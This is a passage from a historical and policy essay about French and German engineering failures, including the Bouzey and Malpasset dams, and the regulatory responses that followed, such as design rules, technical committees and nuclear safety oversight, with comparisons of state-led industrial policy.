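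France probably never had a better occasion for a licensing law. The designer had no engineering education, he worked outside the state, and the dead were soldiers. Yet the main consequence was that the French came to distrust suspension bridges and almost stopped building them for about twenty years. Nobody restricted who could design them. This was not unreasonable, since an examination in mechanics would have done little to prevent the hidden rust that caused the disaster.

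### The Bouzey dam

The Bouzey dam, near Épinal in eastern France, stored water for the Canal de l'Est, which the state began building in 1874, after the war with Prussia. Engineers began designing the dam in 1876. In *The Failure of the Bouzey Dam in 1895*, the historian Smith (1994) notes that the literature never seems to name the designer. Since the dam served a state canal, the designer was very likely a member of the Corps des Ponts.

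The dam showed clear signs of weakness before it failed. In March 1884 a stretch 135 metres long slid forward by up to 35 centimetres. The canal needed water, so the reservoir stayed in use for another eighteen months while up to 232 litres a second poured through the cracks. The engineers then drained it, studied the foundations for several years and built a massive buttress against the base, but they did not strengthen the upper half. From 1890 the reservoir was often almost full. The engineers at first measured the wall's movement with a theodolite, but in 1893 they began sighting pegs by eye instead.

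Early on 27 April 1895, a workman who had stopped on the dam to talk to a mason below had to jump over a widening crack to escape. The top ten metres or so of the wall broke away along a length of about 180 metres, but the repaired base did not move. The mason was the first of 85 people to drown in the flood.

A special commission of the corps published a report the same year, and a separate tribunal appointed three experts. Two of the three thought the wall had sheared off along a sloping surface. Smith accepts that this was probably how it finally gave way, but argues that it had cracked first and that water in the crack then caused it to fail.

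### How water pressure tips a wall

Masonry resists squeezing (compression) well but pulling (tension) badly. A dam of this type, called a gravity dam, holds back water by its own weight. Engineers combine the downward force of the weight and the sideways push of the water into a single slanting force. If this force crosses a horizontal section of the wall within the middle third of its thickness, the whole section is in compression. If it crosses nearer the downstream edge, the side facing the water is in tension. The Scottish engineer William Rankine had warned in 1872 that no part of a dam should be in tension.

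At Bouzey the dam broke ten metres below the water surface, where the wall was 5.3 metres thick. Water weighs one tonne per cubic metre, so the pressure rose from zero at the surface to ten tonnes per square metre at the break. The total push on each metre of the dam's length was therefore ½ × 10 × 10 = 50 tonnes, acting a third of the way up, 3.3 metres above the break. Smith's stress figures imply that the masonry above the break weighed about 95 tonnes per metre of length and that this weight acted about 2.8 metres from the downstream edge.

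If the slice tips over, it turns about that downstream edge. The turning effect of each force is its size multiplied by its distance from the edge.

| Force on a one-metre slice | Size (tonnes) | Distance (metres) | Turning effect (tonne-metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the masonry | 95 | 2.8 | About 270, holding the wall down |
| Sideways push of the water | 50 | 3.3 | 167, tipping it over |
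| Upward push in a crack two metres deep | 20 | 4.3 | 86, tipping it over |

Before the wall cracks, only the first two forces act. The weight has about 60 per cent more turning effect than the water, enough to keep the wall from tipping over. Dividing the difference, 103 tonne-metres, by the weight, 95 tonnes, puts the combined force 1.1 metres from the downstream edge. The middle third of the wall's thickness starts 1.8 metres from that edge, so the force falls outside it and the water side is in tension. Smith puts this tension at about 1.4 kilograms per square centimetre. Good mortar might have withstood it, but the mortar at Bouzey had bonded poorly to the stone.

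French dam designers had considered cracks of this kind and thought them tolerable. They ignored any strength the mortar had in tension and checked that the uncracked part of the section could carry the load. At Bouzey, with a crack two metres deep, the highest compression in the remaining 3.3 metres was 5.9 kilograms per square centimetre, well within the strength of the masonry.

They had left out the water that would enter the crack. At that depth it pushes upwards with ten tonnes on every square metre, or 20 tonnes in all. This push, called uplift, acts near the water face, far from the edge about which the wall turns, so it has a large turning effect. The two tipping forces together now exert 253 tonne-metres against 270, which cuts the margin from 60 per cent to about 7. Uplift also makes the wall easier to slide, because it cancels a fifth of the weight that creates friction.

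According to Smith, uplift raised the tension at the tip of the crack to 3.8 kilograms per square centimetre. The crack therefore lengthened and let in more water, which increased the uplift. On the figures in the table, the slice would tip over once the crack was about 2.6 metres deep, half the thickness of the wall.

Each slice of a real dam is stronger than it would be alone, because the neighbouring slices help to hold it. At Bouzey, the water face was given a waterproof coating from time to time, and the water level fell when the canal was busy. Smith thinks these things explain why the dam survived as long as it did.

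The designer's mistake was in a method that others also used. Neither the calculations of 1876 nor those made before the repair included tension on the water side. The designer apparently used the engineer Bouvier's popular procedure, which gave the stress only on the downstream side. An examination in 1876 might well have tested candidates on Bouvier's method. A broader one could have covered Rankine's warning, which had been in print for four years, but only if the examiners had taken it seriously.

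### Rules for dams

Mesnager, a retired inspector general of the corps, said in the lecture *Les Barrages Hydrauliques* (1928) that France had no official design rules for gravity dams until the Bouzey dam failed. The ministry of agriculture issued a circular two years later, and its annex, *Annexe a la Circulaire Ministérielle du 15 Juin 1897* (1903), covered the review of the stability of reservoir dams.

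The circular instructed engineers to allow for uplift by treating the masonry as lighter than it was, and to investigate shear. But Smith notes that a circular of the same year made Bouvier's method compulsory, although that method may have helped to hide the fault at Bouzey. A ministry can use circulars to correct a mistake quickly across a whole profession, but it can also make the whole profession repeat one.

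Maurice Lévy, who had given expert evidence on Bouzey, wanted a stricter rule, under which no tension could develop in a dam even if water got into the masonry. In practice, the compression at the water face had to exceed the pressure of the water beside it. Ten metres down, that meant at least one kilogram per square centimetre of compression, where Bouzey had 1.4 of tension. Lévy was an inspector general of the Ponts et Chaussées, according to his obituary from the Académie des sciences, so the criticism came from inside the corps.

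In 1923 the ministry of public works issued new rules that dropped Lévy's condition. Mesnager complained that this saved a little money and did nothing for safety. Smith is less favourable to the condition, which he says came from some people's misreading of the 1897 circular and led to some very broad dams. Mesnager was not neutral, because he held a patent on a rival type of dam. But his experiments at the corps's school had shown that the part of a dam closest to the foundation, nearly half of the structure, did not behave as the new rules assumed.

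The rules also affected what engineers were willing to design. Mesnager recommended arch dams, which curve upstream and carry the push of the water into the sides of the valley. They need only a third to a half as much material as gravity dams, and he pointed out that no American arch dam was known to have failed. He wondered why France had so few, and suspected that engineers thought they would be personally exposed if they departed from the type of dam the ministry had studied. Official design rules can thus constrain a profession about as firmly as a licence, though they restrict what engineers design rather than who may practise.

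### Malpasset

After the Second World War, the department of the Var, on the Mediterranean coast, needed water for its towns and farms. It chose André Coyne, the most famous dam engineer in France, to design a dam at Malpasset, above Fréjus. Coyne had studied at the École Polytechnique and the École des Ponts et Chaussées and had run the state's technical service for large dams. He founded a private firm with his son-in-law in 1947, and had also been president of the International Commission on Large Dams. Larouzée and Duffaut report in *La rupture du barrage de Malpasset (France, 1959)* (2021) that Coyne told a symposium in 1956 that arch dams were the only type that had never failed.

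The original plan was for a gravity dam. Coyne moved the site about 200 metres downstream and designed a thin arch. The geologist, Georges Corroy, had no particular experience with dams and approved the move by letter without a new survey. The project spent 8 million of the 27 million francs set aside for geology.

A dry period and a dispute over a mine upstream kept the reservoir from filling for five years. Then heavy rain at the end of November 1959 raised the water the last four metres in less than three days. The corps of rural engineers asked on 30 November to release some water. The Ponts et Chaussées refused because the flow could have damaged a motorway bridge under construction downstream. The engineers opened the outlet at about six in the evening on 2 December. The dam burst just after nine, and 423 people died.

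Water pressure had again built up where the designers did not expect it. The arch pressed so hard on the left bank that it closed the fine cracks in the rock. In laboratory tests, most kinds of rock became at most 10 or 20 times less permeable under pressure. Some samples from Malpasset became more than 100 times less permeable, according to Duffaut (2009), in *Cinquantenaire de la rupture des fondations et du barrage de Malpasset (Var)*. The squeezed rock therefore acted as an underground extension of the dam, and the reservoir pushed against it. Underneath, a fault sloped up towards the downstream side. A large wedge of rock slid up along this fault and took the foot of the dam with it.

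Lévy had explained uplift clearly in 1895, but Duffaut writes that engineers neglected it in arch dams because such a thin wall gives the water little surface to push up on. This reasoning is correct for the concrete but leaves out the rock. France had treated the lesson of Bouzey as a rule about gravity dams, so it did not help with arch dams.

Three days after the disaster, two ministers appointed a commission of six engineers. None of them was a geologist, so they called in Jean Goguel, who ran the national geological survey. The court at Draguignan named six other experts and, when they could not agree, six more. In October 1964 fourteen of the eighteen judged that nobody could have foreseen the failure. The court acquitted the two defendants, a chief engineer of the rural corps and the head of the firm that had measured the dam's movements. Coyne had died in 1960. The victims' side obtained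 a second trial, which also ended in acquittals, and in 1967 the highest court found nobody at fault.

Goguel did not think this settled the matter. In a letter to *Le Monde* he blamed a complex chain of misjudgements and regretted that nobody had looked into what misled Coyne. Larouzée and Duffaut, who take up much the same point, note that nobody measured the dam before it began to fill, so later measurements had no baseline. The results from July 1959 showed noticeable movement low in the dam, but they went from office to office, and nobody who could interpret them saw them in time. A commission of qualified engineers supervised hydroelectric dams, but Malpasset, an irrigation dam, came only under the local office of the Ponts et Chaussées.

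The government filled these gaps. A decree of 13 June 1966 created a permanent technical committee to examine every planned dam more than 20 metres high. A circular of 14 August 1970, cited in a later text by the Ministère du Développement durable, covered the surveillance of dams that could endanger the public. Designers also began to drain the rock under arch dams and to test it more thoroughly.

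Much later, France introduced something like a licence for dam work. The *Guide méthodologique* lists an order of 18 February 2010 that sets out the categories and criteria for officially approving organisations that work on dam and dyke safety. The approval goes to the organisation, and individual engineers don't need their own.

A personal licence would probably have changed little at Malpasset. Coyne would have passed any test his colleagues could have set. Corroy said at the trial that he had been in awe of Coyne, and a certificate would only have added to his awe. A specialised licence might have helped with Corroy's part if it had required a geologist with experience of dams, but the 1966 committee could deal with the same weakness by sending a project back.

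### Two German collapses

The town of Bad Reichenhall in Bavaria built its ice rink between 1971 and 1973 to a design by the architect Hans Jürgen Schmidt-Schicketanz. Deep hollow beams of glued timber held up the roof. On 2 January 2006 the roof collapsed under heavy snow and killed 15 people, 12 of them children. Officials had called off an ice hockey session that day because they were worried about the roof.

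Investigators found several causes. The glue was unsuitable for damp air and had weakened over three decades, the beams were much deeper than their official approval allowed, and the calculations contained mistakes. They found no sign that an independent engineer had checked those calculations. In 2008 a court convicted the engineer responsible for the roof's design and gave him a suspended sentence.

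Germany already had checking engineers when the rink was built, so the missing check was a failure to apply the existing system. In 2006 the state building ministers responded with advice on how owners should have their buildings inspected, with the most frequent inspections for structures whose collapse would endanger many people. The Verein Deutscher Ingenieure published a guideline on regular inspections in 2010. Neither the advice nor the guideline required designers to pass a new examination.

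Early on 11 September 2024, about 100 metres of the Carola Bridge in Dresden fell into the Elbe. No one was killed. The bridge had three parallel decks of prestressed concrete, which is compressed by tightly stretched steel so that it can span further, and the part that fell belonged to the deck that carried the trams. The bridge was completed in 1971 in East Germany, where the state owned the large design offices and construction firms.

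The city asked Steffen Marx, a professor at Dresden's technical university, to find out what caused the collapse. He concluded in 2025 that moisture had started to crack the steel during construction, before the concrete and grout protected it, and that decades of traffic had then worn it out. He thought the usual inspections could not have predicted the collapse. By June 2025 the city was demolishing the whole bridge.

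Officials responded by looking for other bridges with the same steel. Saxony closed one at Bad Schandau, further up the Elbe, for several months until load tests showed that lighter traffic could use it again. This was a sensible response to a faulty material, because a licensing examination for today's engineers would not fix steel that had been cracking since about 1970.

### Why did no licence follow?

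| Failure | Deaths | Designer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalides bridge, 1826 | None | Navier, a corps engineer | The company gave up the bridge |
| Angers, 1850 | More than 200 | Chaley, a private builder | Few new suspension bridges for about 20 years |
| Bouzey, 1895 | 85 | Unknown, probably a corps engineer | Design rules in 1897 and 1923 |
| Malpasset, 1959 | 423 | Coyne, trained by the state, in private practice | A technical committee in 1966, surveillance rules in 1970 |
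| Bad Reichenhall, 2006 | 15 | A private architect and an engineer | Advice to owners on inspection |
| Carola Bridge, 2024 | None | East German state industry | Checks on similar bridges |

None of these failures led to a general licence for engineers, even when hundreds of people died. Bouzey and Malpasset did, however, change how France regulated dams.

One explanation is that the state already employed the designers, so it could change how they calculated by sending them a circular, without a law or a board. This fits Bouzey well, but Chaley never belonged to the corps, Coyne had left state service twelve years before Malpasset failed, and the designers at Bad Reichenhall worked privately.

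The American comparison also weakens this explanation. Mulholland was a public employee too, as head of the Los Angeles water department, and the city owned the St Francis dam, but California still licensed civil engineers. It put dams under state supervision in the same year, so a government can respond to one disaster with both a licence and an inspectorate. Unlike California, France had a national corps with its own laboratories, senior council and power to draft rules for a minister. After Bouzey and Malpasset, the French government already had people who could judge engineers' work, so it had less need to create a licensing board.

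Weak professional associations may also help explain why early disasters in France did not lead to licensing. Licensing laws usually need somebody to campaign for them, and French law restricted occupational associations until 1884. Civil engineers in private practice formed a society in 1848, two years before the bridge at Angers fell, but it was too young to press for much. This explanation is weaker for later disasters, because French engineers were organised well enough by 1934 to win protection for their diploma, and they still did not get a licence after Malpasset. It hardly applies to Germany, where the Verein Deutscher Ingenieure was large and influential, although its mixed membership gave it little reason to ask for a strict licence.

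The causes of the failures probably mattered as much as either of these. Licensing is a natural response when an unqualified person does something a qualified one would not. Mulholland could be portrayed that way, and German speculative builders fitted the description well enough that parliament let officials ban them in 1907. It did not fit Navier or Coyne. Chaley lacked formal qualifications, but the rust in his cables was a problem of inspection. At Bouzey the whole profession had overlooked the same problem, so the useful remedy was to change what every engineer calculated.

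This evidence comes from only four famous disasters, which are too few to rule out a modest effect. If each fatal disaster had a one-in-four chance of leading to a licensing law, four in a row would still produce no law about 32 per cent of the time. If the chance were one in two, that would happen only about 6 per cent of the time. Both figures treat the cases as independent, which they are not, because three of the four happened in the same country under the same corps.

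The German cases are especially weak evidence because both date from this century, long after Germany had settled on protected titles and checking engineers. They are little help in judging what a major collapse might have done in 1910, when American states were beginning to pass their licensing laws. The California and Texas cases are hand-picked as well, since people remember those disasters partly because laws followed. A fairer test would list every structural failure that killed at least ten people in France, Germany and the American states between about 1850 and 1950, and count how often a licensing bill came before a legislature in the next five years. It would also have to count the bills that no disaster had preceded, as in Wyoming.

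## Did state-trained engineers advance technology?

French state engineers helped industry most when the government wanted one large system and could buy it itself, and much less when many small firms had to learn a new skill. Ziegler found this by comparing how France and West Germany handled digital telephone exchanges and computer-controlled machine tools in the 1970s and 1980s. West Germany had almost the opposite results.

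### Telephone exchanges

In the 1970s, the public monopolies that ran the French and German telephone networks had to decide which of two new kinds of exchange to buy. In a semi-electronic exchange, a computer controlled the calls but small mechanical relays still connected the callers. A fully electronic exchange turned voices into digital signals and used no relays.

France had a corps of telecommunications engineers. Some did research at the Centre national d'études des télécommunications, a group of state laboratories that dated from 1944, while others helped run the telephone administration and choose its equipment. The laboratory at Lannion, in Brittany, developed the E-10, which in 1970 became the first fully electronic exchange in any public network. That same year, some of the younger engineers published a book under a pseudonym that attacked the inertia of the ministry's administrators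 and called for massive investment in telephones. The government agreed to the investment a few years later.

In 1976 the French state planned to favour semi-electronic exchanges from Thomson over the fully electronic E-10, which its own corps engineers had invented and were developing at Alcatel. Many experts still thought fully electronic exchanges might never become common. In October 1977, speakers at a conference in Atlanta showed that components had become cheap enough to make fully electronic exchanges the better value, and the administration soon moved its orders to the E-10. Thomson had no experience with the technology and left the business in 1983, while Alcatel became one of the world's leading suppliers.

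The French administration had picked the wrong technology, but it employed people who understood the alternative, and it controlled enough of the market to switch quickly, although Thomson bore much of the cost.

The German post office, the Bundespost, had fewer experts of its own. Siemens had most of the knowledge, and since early in the twentieth century the state had adopted Siemens designs as its standards, provided that the company licensed its patents to smaller suppliers. By the 1980s the Bundespost's technical office in Darmstadt employed about 2,000 people, who tested equipment and supervised suppliers but did not develop products. They still interfered in the firms' work, and one official complained that the office did so down to the "last screw".

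Siemens began work on a semi-electronic exchange, the EWS, in 1967. It had to redesign the EWS almost continually as components improved, and the suppliers then had to adopt each change to the common standard. The project ended in 1979, and the Bundespost announced that it would evaluate fully electronic prototypes in 1981.

Ziegler compares how the two governments made decisions but gives no figures for telephone prices or service quality. The French success is also weak evidence about the Corps des Ponts or the Corps des Mines. The telecommunications corps did not usually rank among the most prestigious, and Ziegler considers it one of the few that still had the technical expertise on which the others had built their reputations.

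### Machine tools

Machine tools cut and shape metal parts. In the mid-1970s their makers, many of them small firms, had to learn to add computerised controls. Engineers already understood the technology fairly well, but the firms needed people who could combine software with metalworking.

From 1975 to 1985 French governments tried to help the industry. They offered cheap loans to buyers of advanced tools, planned public purchases and regional research centres, signed contracts with individual firms and reorganised failing ones. Only the contracts and reorganisations had much effect. Officials spent much of 1982 planning mergers, often between weak firms that had long been rivals, and one industrialist doubted that "marrying cadavers" could create a fruitful business. The Socialist government had promised the industry 2.2 billion francs over three years, but it used much the same methods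 as its predecessor.

French experts also disagreed about how to automate. The *mécaniciens* wanted to link separate machines gradually, while the *électroniciens* wanted a central computer to control them all. In early 1981 the industry ministry sided with the *électroniciens* and funded robots and automated production, mostly at large manufacturers such as Renault and Peugeot. This helped the toolmakers' customers but did little for the toolmakers. The education ministry's purchases of new machines were also of limited use, because few teachers knew how to operate them.

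France had the necessary software skills. The French company NUM made successful computer controls, but it adapted them for foreign toolmakers at least as quickly as for French ones. Sales to foreign producers grew from 8 per cent of its revenue in 1981 to about 30 per cent in 1987.

German officials gave small grants to many firms and had outside organisations administer them, including a technology centre set up under the Verein Deutscher Ingenieure. A firm had to pay at least half the cost of its project, and the maximum grant was between 400,000 and 800,000 marks. The microelectronics programme had 450 million marks for 1981 to 1983, enough for more than 500 grants of 800,000 marks. The outside organisations learned in detail what problems the firms faced, which helped the ministry refine later programmes.

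Research institutes in Berlin and Stuttgart had a similar dispute about automation, but the German government deliberately supported both approaches. As a result, small firms that could not risk automating everything at once could automate in steps.

| | France | West Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world machine-tool output, 1975 | 4.97% | 17.76% |
| Share of world machine-tool output, 1985 | 2.07% | 14.75% |
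| Employees, 1975 | 26,859 | 102,000 |
| Employees, 1985 | 12,050 | 88,000 |

Germany's and France's shares of world output each fell by about three percentage points, a decline of 17 per cent for Germany and 58 per cent for France.

### Why did the results differ?

Ziegler attributes the difference to how engineers related to the state and to other workers. Members of a French corps trained together and later worked in laboratories, ministries and firms. A big project needs a fairly small number of people to coordinate research, money and orders, and corps members could do this through people they already knew.

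To spread a skill through an industry, officials need to know what small firms lack and who could teach them. French state engineers ranked far above mechanical engineers, and skilled machinists had few ties to engineers of any kind, so this information seldom reached officials in Paris. In Germany, machinists could advance through further training, and their union had a say in policy. The German government also consulted the Verein Deutscher Ingenieure, which mechanical engineers dominated.

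On this account, a corps makes large projects easier, but the gap between ranks makes it hard to spread skills. A country could have a corps without the gap, and Ziegler suggests that Japan came close, since its officials ran large technology projects while professional associations spread better production methods among firms.

The structure of the two industries offers a simpler explanation. French planners had a rule of thumb that planning worked only where a fifth of the firms produced four-fifths of the output, which was true of telephone equipment but not of machine tools. This probably explains much of the French record, but Germany also had a telephone monopoly and scattered toolmakers, and it did better in machine tools than in telephone equipment.

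German toolmakers were also among the world's leaders before the programmes began, and Ziegler admits that it is hard to tell how much of their success was due to policy. His figures also give some reason to doubt that poor skills caused the French decline. In 1975 every thousand French workers in the industry produced about 0.19 per cent of world output, compared with 0.17 per cent for every thousand Germans. Ten years later both figures were about 0.17. French firms were producing as much per worker as German ones even as the French industry shrank, although these figures do not measure how advanced their machines were.

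Apprenticeship may have mattered more than anything the state did with its engineers. Schriewer's *«Profesión» versus «cultura técnica»* (2001) reports that two-thirds of German craft apprentices in the early twentieth century worked for masters who belonged to guilds, while in France craft apprenticeship had lost almost all importance. Even at its most liberal, German law treated apprenticeship as education rather than ordinary employment. Ziegler counts vocational training as part of the German system, so the two explanations overlap. But if France mainly lacked apprenticeships, reforming its corps would not have saved its toolmakers.

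Ziegler accepts that four cases cannot prove a general theory. Only one of them is a large French project, though he mentions that the state had used the same approach successfully for nuclear power, aerospace, oil exploration and railways. Picon (2007), in *French engineers and social thought, 18–20th centuries*, traces the habit of launching vast programmes from a canal plan of 1821–22 to the Plan Calcul of 1967, which was meant to build up a French computer industry. A fair test would judge all these programmes, including any that failed.

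### Did the early schools help industry?

The German states hoped that their technical schools would help industry catch up with Britain. König concludes that, with a few exceptions, the early schools contributed little to industrialisation. His main evidence is that most of their graduates went into public service. Industry began to recruit from the schools in earnest only after about 1870. König thinks that engineers contributed considerably to German industry from the late nineteenth century on. Many were designers, who strengthened machine-building by adapting machines to what customers wanted.

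Career records can understate what the early schools achieved, because an official who builds a good road also helps the factories along it. The evidence is also thin. Homburg notes in *The Teaching of Chemistry at the German Polytechnic Schools, 1803-1860* that even the general history of German polytechnic education is poorly documented for the first half of the nineteenth century.

The evidence on transport in France is better. *Networks of Change* (Savini, Le Chapelain and colleagues, 2026) compiles annual figures on steam engines in 89 departments from 1840 to 1911. Railways may have gone to places that were already industrialising, so the paper uses the straight-line routes implied by national railway plans to isolate the railways' effect. It finds that an extra 100 kilometres of railway in a department led to about six more steam engines per 10,000 inhabitants around 1865, and more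 than nine by 1900.

State engineers deserve some of the credit for this, since the council of the Ponts et Chaussées reviewed railway projects. But private companies also built and ran lines, and the study does not separate the corps's contribution from theirs.

Savini and colleagues also estimated travel times from each department to centres of engineering education. Better access to them increased the use of steam only from the 1890s, when the engines had become more complex. By then, institutes of applied science at provincial universities such as Grenoble and Nancy were teaching subjects that suited local industries. König's dates for Germany are similar, so in both countries engineering schools seem to have helped industry most late in the century, once they were training people to work in it.

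### Studies of schools and growth

Several economists have tried to measure how technical education affected growth. None of the studies below compares places with a state corps to places without one, which would be difficult in France because the corps covered the whole country.

In *Modern secondary education and economic performance*, Semrad (2014) studied the *Gewerbeschulen*, three-year trade schools that Bavaria opened from 1833 for boys of about twelve. In the last two years, pupils spent about a third of their time on technical drawing. Rudolf Diesel, who invented the diesel engine, went to the school in Augsburg. Semrad compared counties that had such a school by 1835 with counties that had none. After allowing for differences such as religion and other schools, the share of the population working in industry in 1882 was about 3 percentage points higher in the counties with trade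 schools. Expected tax revenue was 3 marks per person higher.

However, the schools had mostly opened in big, prosperous towns. Semrad therefore also compared only the 34 counties that had been roughly equally likely to get a school, just seven of which had one. With the full set of controls, only the link with industrial employment remained. The evidence is stronger for the *Realschulen*, which replaced the trade schools in 1877, because Semrad could compare 20 counties that had one with about 30 similar counties that did not. Counties with a Realschule later had more people working in industry and more patents that their owners thought worth paying to renew. Before any adjustment, the difference across all counties was about eight such patents a year per million inhabitants.

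German universities may have helped industry earlier than the technical schools did. *The research university, invention and industry* (2022) compares German cities close to universities with those further away. Invention and manufacturing developed similarly in both groups in the 1700s. After political upheavals around 1800 turned the universities towards science, both shifted towards the cities near them, and firms there were more likely to adopt machinery and win international prizes. This evidence is fairly persuasive because the universities were already in place before the change. The finding also suggests that a government could help industry through education without employing the graduates.

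American evidence supports the same view. Valencia Caicedo and Maloney found in *Engineering Growth* that US counties with more engineers in 1880 are richer today. An increase of one standard deviation is associated with 10 per cent higher income. To test whether engineers caused the growth, they used the colleges that Congress had supported with land grants from 1862. The government helped pay for these engineers' education but did not organise them into a corps.

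Any such study must account for the possibility that industry created the demand for technical education. *The Impact of Industrialization on Secondary Schooling during the Industrial Revolution* (Franck, 2023) uses the opening and closing of mines to show that this happened in France between 1865 and 1887. Industrialisation barely affected how many boys went to high school, but it moved pupils into more applied courses and raised the pay of mathematics teachers.

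### Were French engineers too theoretical?

Critics of the French system argue that selecting engineers for their mathematical ability produces theorists who know little about practical work. The machine-tool case gives this criticism some support. Mechanical engineers had practical skills but low status, and people involved in the French plans recalled that engineering graduates of the 1970s preferred computing, electronics or management to production.

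Germany had no national corps, but its technical colleges also became very theoretical as they tried to match the universities. König thinks they may have overdone it, and describes quarrels between professors who favoured theory and those who favoured practice. He doubts there is a permanent answer. A more practical education makes it harder to apply knowledge to new problems, and a more theoretical one makes it harder to build things.

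Germany coped better because it also had practical intermediate schools, which trained most of its engineers. According to Franck, both the central state and local governments in nineteenth-century France neglected vocational teaching. The lack of practical training below the elite may therefore have done more harm than the elite's mathematical training.

Defenders of the French schools can also point to the results of their mathematical training. Picon argues that French engineers originally valued mathematics for practical tasks such as aiming artillery and designing fortifications. The army's school at Mézières produced Charles-Augustin Coulomb, whose work on how earth presses against a retaining wall is still part of civil engineering. Engineers kept using Navier's theory of structures after his bridge over the Seine failed. The École des Ponts lists Eugène Freyssinet, a pioneer of prestressed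 concrete, among the engineers who modernised French transport.

State engineers also helped found the economics of public works. HET Website's *The French Engineering Tradition* describes a group of nineteenth-century engineers, many trained at the Ponts et Chaussées school, who contributed to economics in the course of their jobs. The best known is Jules Dupuit, who worked out how to value a bridge or road by its worth to the people who use it.

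Suppose 1,000 people a day would cross a free bridge, and each centime of toll stops 50 of them from crossing. The owner earns most by charging 10 centimes, which 500 people pay, for a total of 50 francs a day. But many of those people would have paid more, and the other 500 would have got some benefit from crossing free. If the benefit to each person is the highest toll they would pay, the total benefit of the free bridge is ½ × 20 × 1,000 = 10,000 centimes, or 100 francs a day. A private investor who looked only at the tolls would therefore value the bridge at half its worth to the public.

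State engineers regularly had to judge whether a road or bridge justified its cost to taxpayers, and Dupuit's method gave them a way to do it. The method is good evidence that mathematical training could be useful in public works, but weaker evidence about manufacturing, where French toolmakers needed people who could fit a computer to a lathe.

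## Can a corps judge the works its own members promote?

Engineers could use Dupuit's method to show whether a bridge was worth its cost, but they often belonged to the corps that would build it. A corps can face three conflicts of interest. Its members may review their colleagues' designs, they may staff both a regulator and the industry it regulates, and they may go easy on a firm because they hope to work there later. French nuclear power is the best-documented case of corps members staffing both the regulator and the industry, and members there also reviewed their colleagues' designs.

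### Reviewing a colleague's design

French state engineers habitually compared themselves to judges, which set them apart from British engineers, according to Picon. But unlike judges, the Ponts et Chaussées designed bridges as well as reviewing the designs and disciplining the engineers who got them wrong.

These roles conflicted at Malpasset, where the office that supervised the dam also refused to release water, in order to protect a motorway bridge. The refusal may well have been an honest judgement, since nobody expected the dam to fail. But the office had to weigh the dam's safety against another public work, and no separate dam inspectorate could overrule it.

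Germany's checking engineers partly solve this problem, because they may not check projects they have worked on. French nuclear power began without such a separation. The Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the state's atomic energy commission, developed reactors and was the only body that analysed their safety reports. When Électricité de France (EDF), the national electricity company, began to build its own reactors, it and the CEA often reached a stalemate. Mangeon and Pallez (2018), in *Supplely regulating nuclear risks*, describe how a wider group of experts took over the analysis in 1968 to end these disputes. The group, later called the Permanent Group, included people from the CEA, the industry ministry and EDF, so the company that wanted to run the reactors helped to judge whether they were safe.

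### From boilers to reactors

The Corps des Mines came to nuclear safety through steam boilers, which it had inspected since the nineteenth century. A nuclear power station also makes steam under pressure, and the first ministerial orders on reactors called them "nuclear boilers". Messulam (2017), in *Réguler les risques nucléaires par la souplesse*, describes this inspection system as an insider. The corps posted him to the nuclear safety service in 1983, when he was a young member.

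Boiler owners and makers, inspection bodies and the administration argued over technical questions before a central commission, and the administration based its decisions on the commission's opinions. The existing experts accepted newcomers who had contributed regularly to the commission's work; a diploma alone was not enough. Messulam concedes that this system invites criticism, and thinks it acceptable only if the officials in charge act impartially and answer to elected politicians. In practice, ministers and members of parliament took little interest in boilers.

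In 1973 the government created a nuclear safety service, the SCSIN, inside the industry ministry and gave the Corps des Mines the leading role in it. The official history by ASN, the safety authority, links this decision to the first accident at the Saint-Laurent-des-Eaux power station. In 1976 the CEA's safety experts became an institute, the IPSN, but remained part of the CEA.

Members of the corps, including Pierre Guillaumat, André Giraud and Georges Besse, also held some of the highest posts in the French nuclear programme. Giraud ran the CEA from 1970 to 1978 and then became industry minister, which put him in charge of both the safety service and the ministry that oversaw EDF and the CEA.

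Corps members never dominated the industry, however. Many of its experts were physicists and engineers who had worked on the French atomic bomb. The corps mattered mainly because it supplied people for the top posts.

### Rules made in private

Mangeon and Pallez studied about 300 documents from 1960 to 1985, including minutes, inspection reports and letters. They describe a "small world" of people who had attended the same schools, moved between the same organisations and trusted engineers' judgement more than formal rules. Foreigners called the French approach "French cooking". The safety service's first offices were at Saclay, on the same site as the CEA. In 1980, EDF was France's only operator of nuclear power stations, while Germany had five operators.

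In July 1977 the ministry wrote to EDF that each reactor should have at most a one in a million chance per year of an accident with unacceptable consequences. At that rate, the 58 reactors France eventually operated would together have about a 1 in 430 chance of such an accident in forty years. EDF replied in October that the recommendation was poorly founded and premature. In March 1978 the ministry wrote that its figures were only orders of magnitude.

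EDF may have been right. Engineers were still learning how to estimate such small probabilities, and a limit offers little protection if nobody can reliably calculate whether it is met. But the ministry did not publish the letters, so nobody outside this group could judge whether it had given way because EDF's argument was good or because the company was powerful.

The safety service was also poorly placed to argue, because it had few staff and little technical expertise of its own. The CEA and EDF drafted the basic safety rules, and the service approved them. By the mid-1980s France had about thirty of these rules, whereas the American regulator had published nearly a hundred guides by the end of the 1970s. French power stations took an average of six years to build, compared with ten for American ones, and French officials saw this as an argument for keeping regulation light.

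Exports gave the French nuclear industry a reason to want more rules. In 1974 a South African electricity company, ESKOM, invited bids for two reactors at Koeberg and complained that the French offer rested on weak national regulations. The reactor builder Framatome still won the contract, partly because Dutch members of parliament objected to their country's part in the rival American-led bid. EDF and Framatome then began writing down their design rules so they could sell reactors to other countries.

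### How the safety authority became independent

On 1 May 1986 Messulam was at the Cruas power station for a test when fallout from Chernobyl set off its radiation alarms. The health ministry's radiation protection service had measurements from across the country, but its head, Pierre Pellerin, refused to share them with the public, the nuclear safety service or the industry minister. When the engineers at Cruas asked what was happening, the service told them only that the radioactivity did not come from their site.

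This secrecy did lasting damage to public trust, but it is not evidence against the Corps des Mines in particular. Pellerin's service belonged to a different ministry from the one that promoted nuclear power, and it was more secretive than the engineers it withheld information from. Moving a safety body out of the industry ministry is therefore not enough to make it open.

The safety service changed most under André-Claude Lacoste, a member of the Corps des Mines who took charge in 1993. He published a scale for rating the seriousness of incidents and made some reprimands to operators public. Messulam writes that Lacoste used the political pressure after Chernobyl to build a regulator that could stand up to both operators and politicians.

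In 1998 the member of parliament Jean-Yves Le Déaut proposed a legal basis for this independence in *Le système français de radioprotection, de contrôle et de sécurité nucléaire*, which set out several ways to reorganise the system and the contents of a possible law. He wanted a safety authority outside the ministries and a technical institute outside the CEA, and he wanted parliament to debate both. At that point, parliament had never passed a law specifically on nuclear safety.

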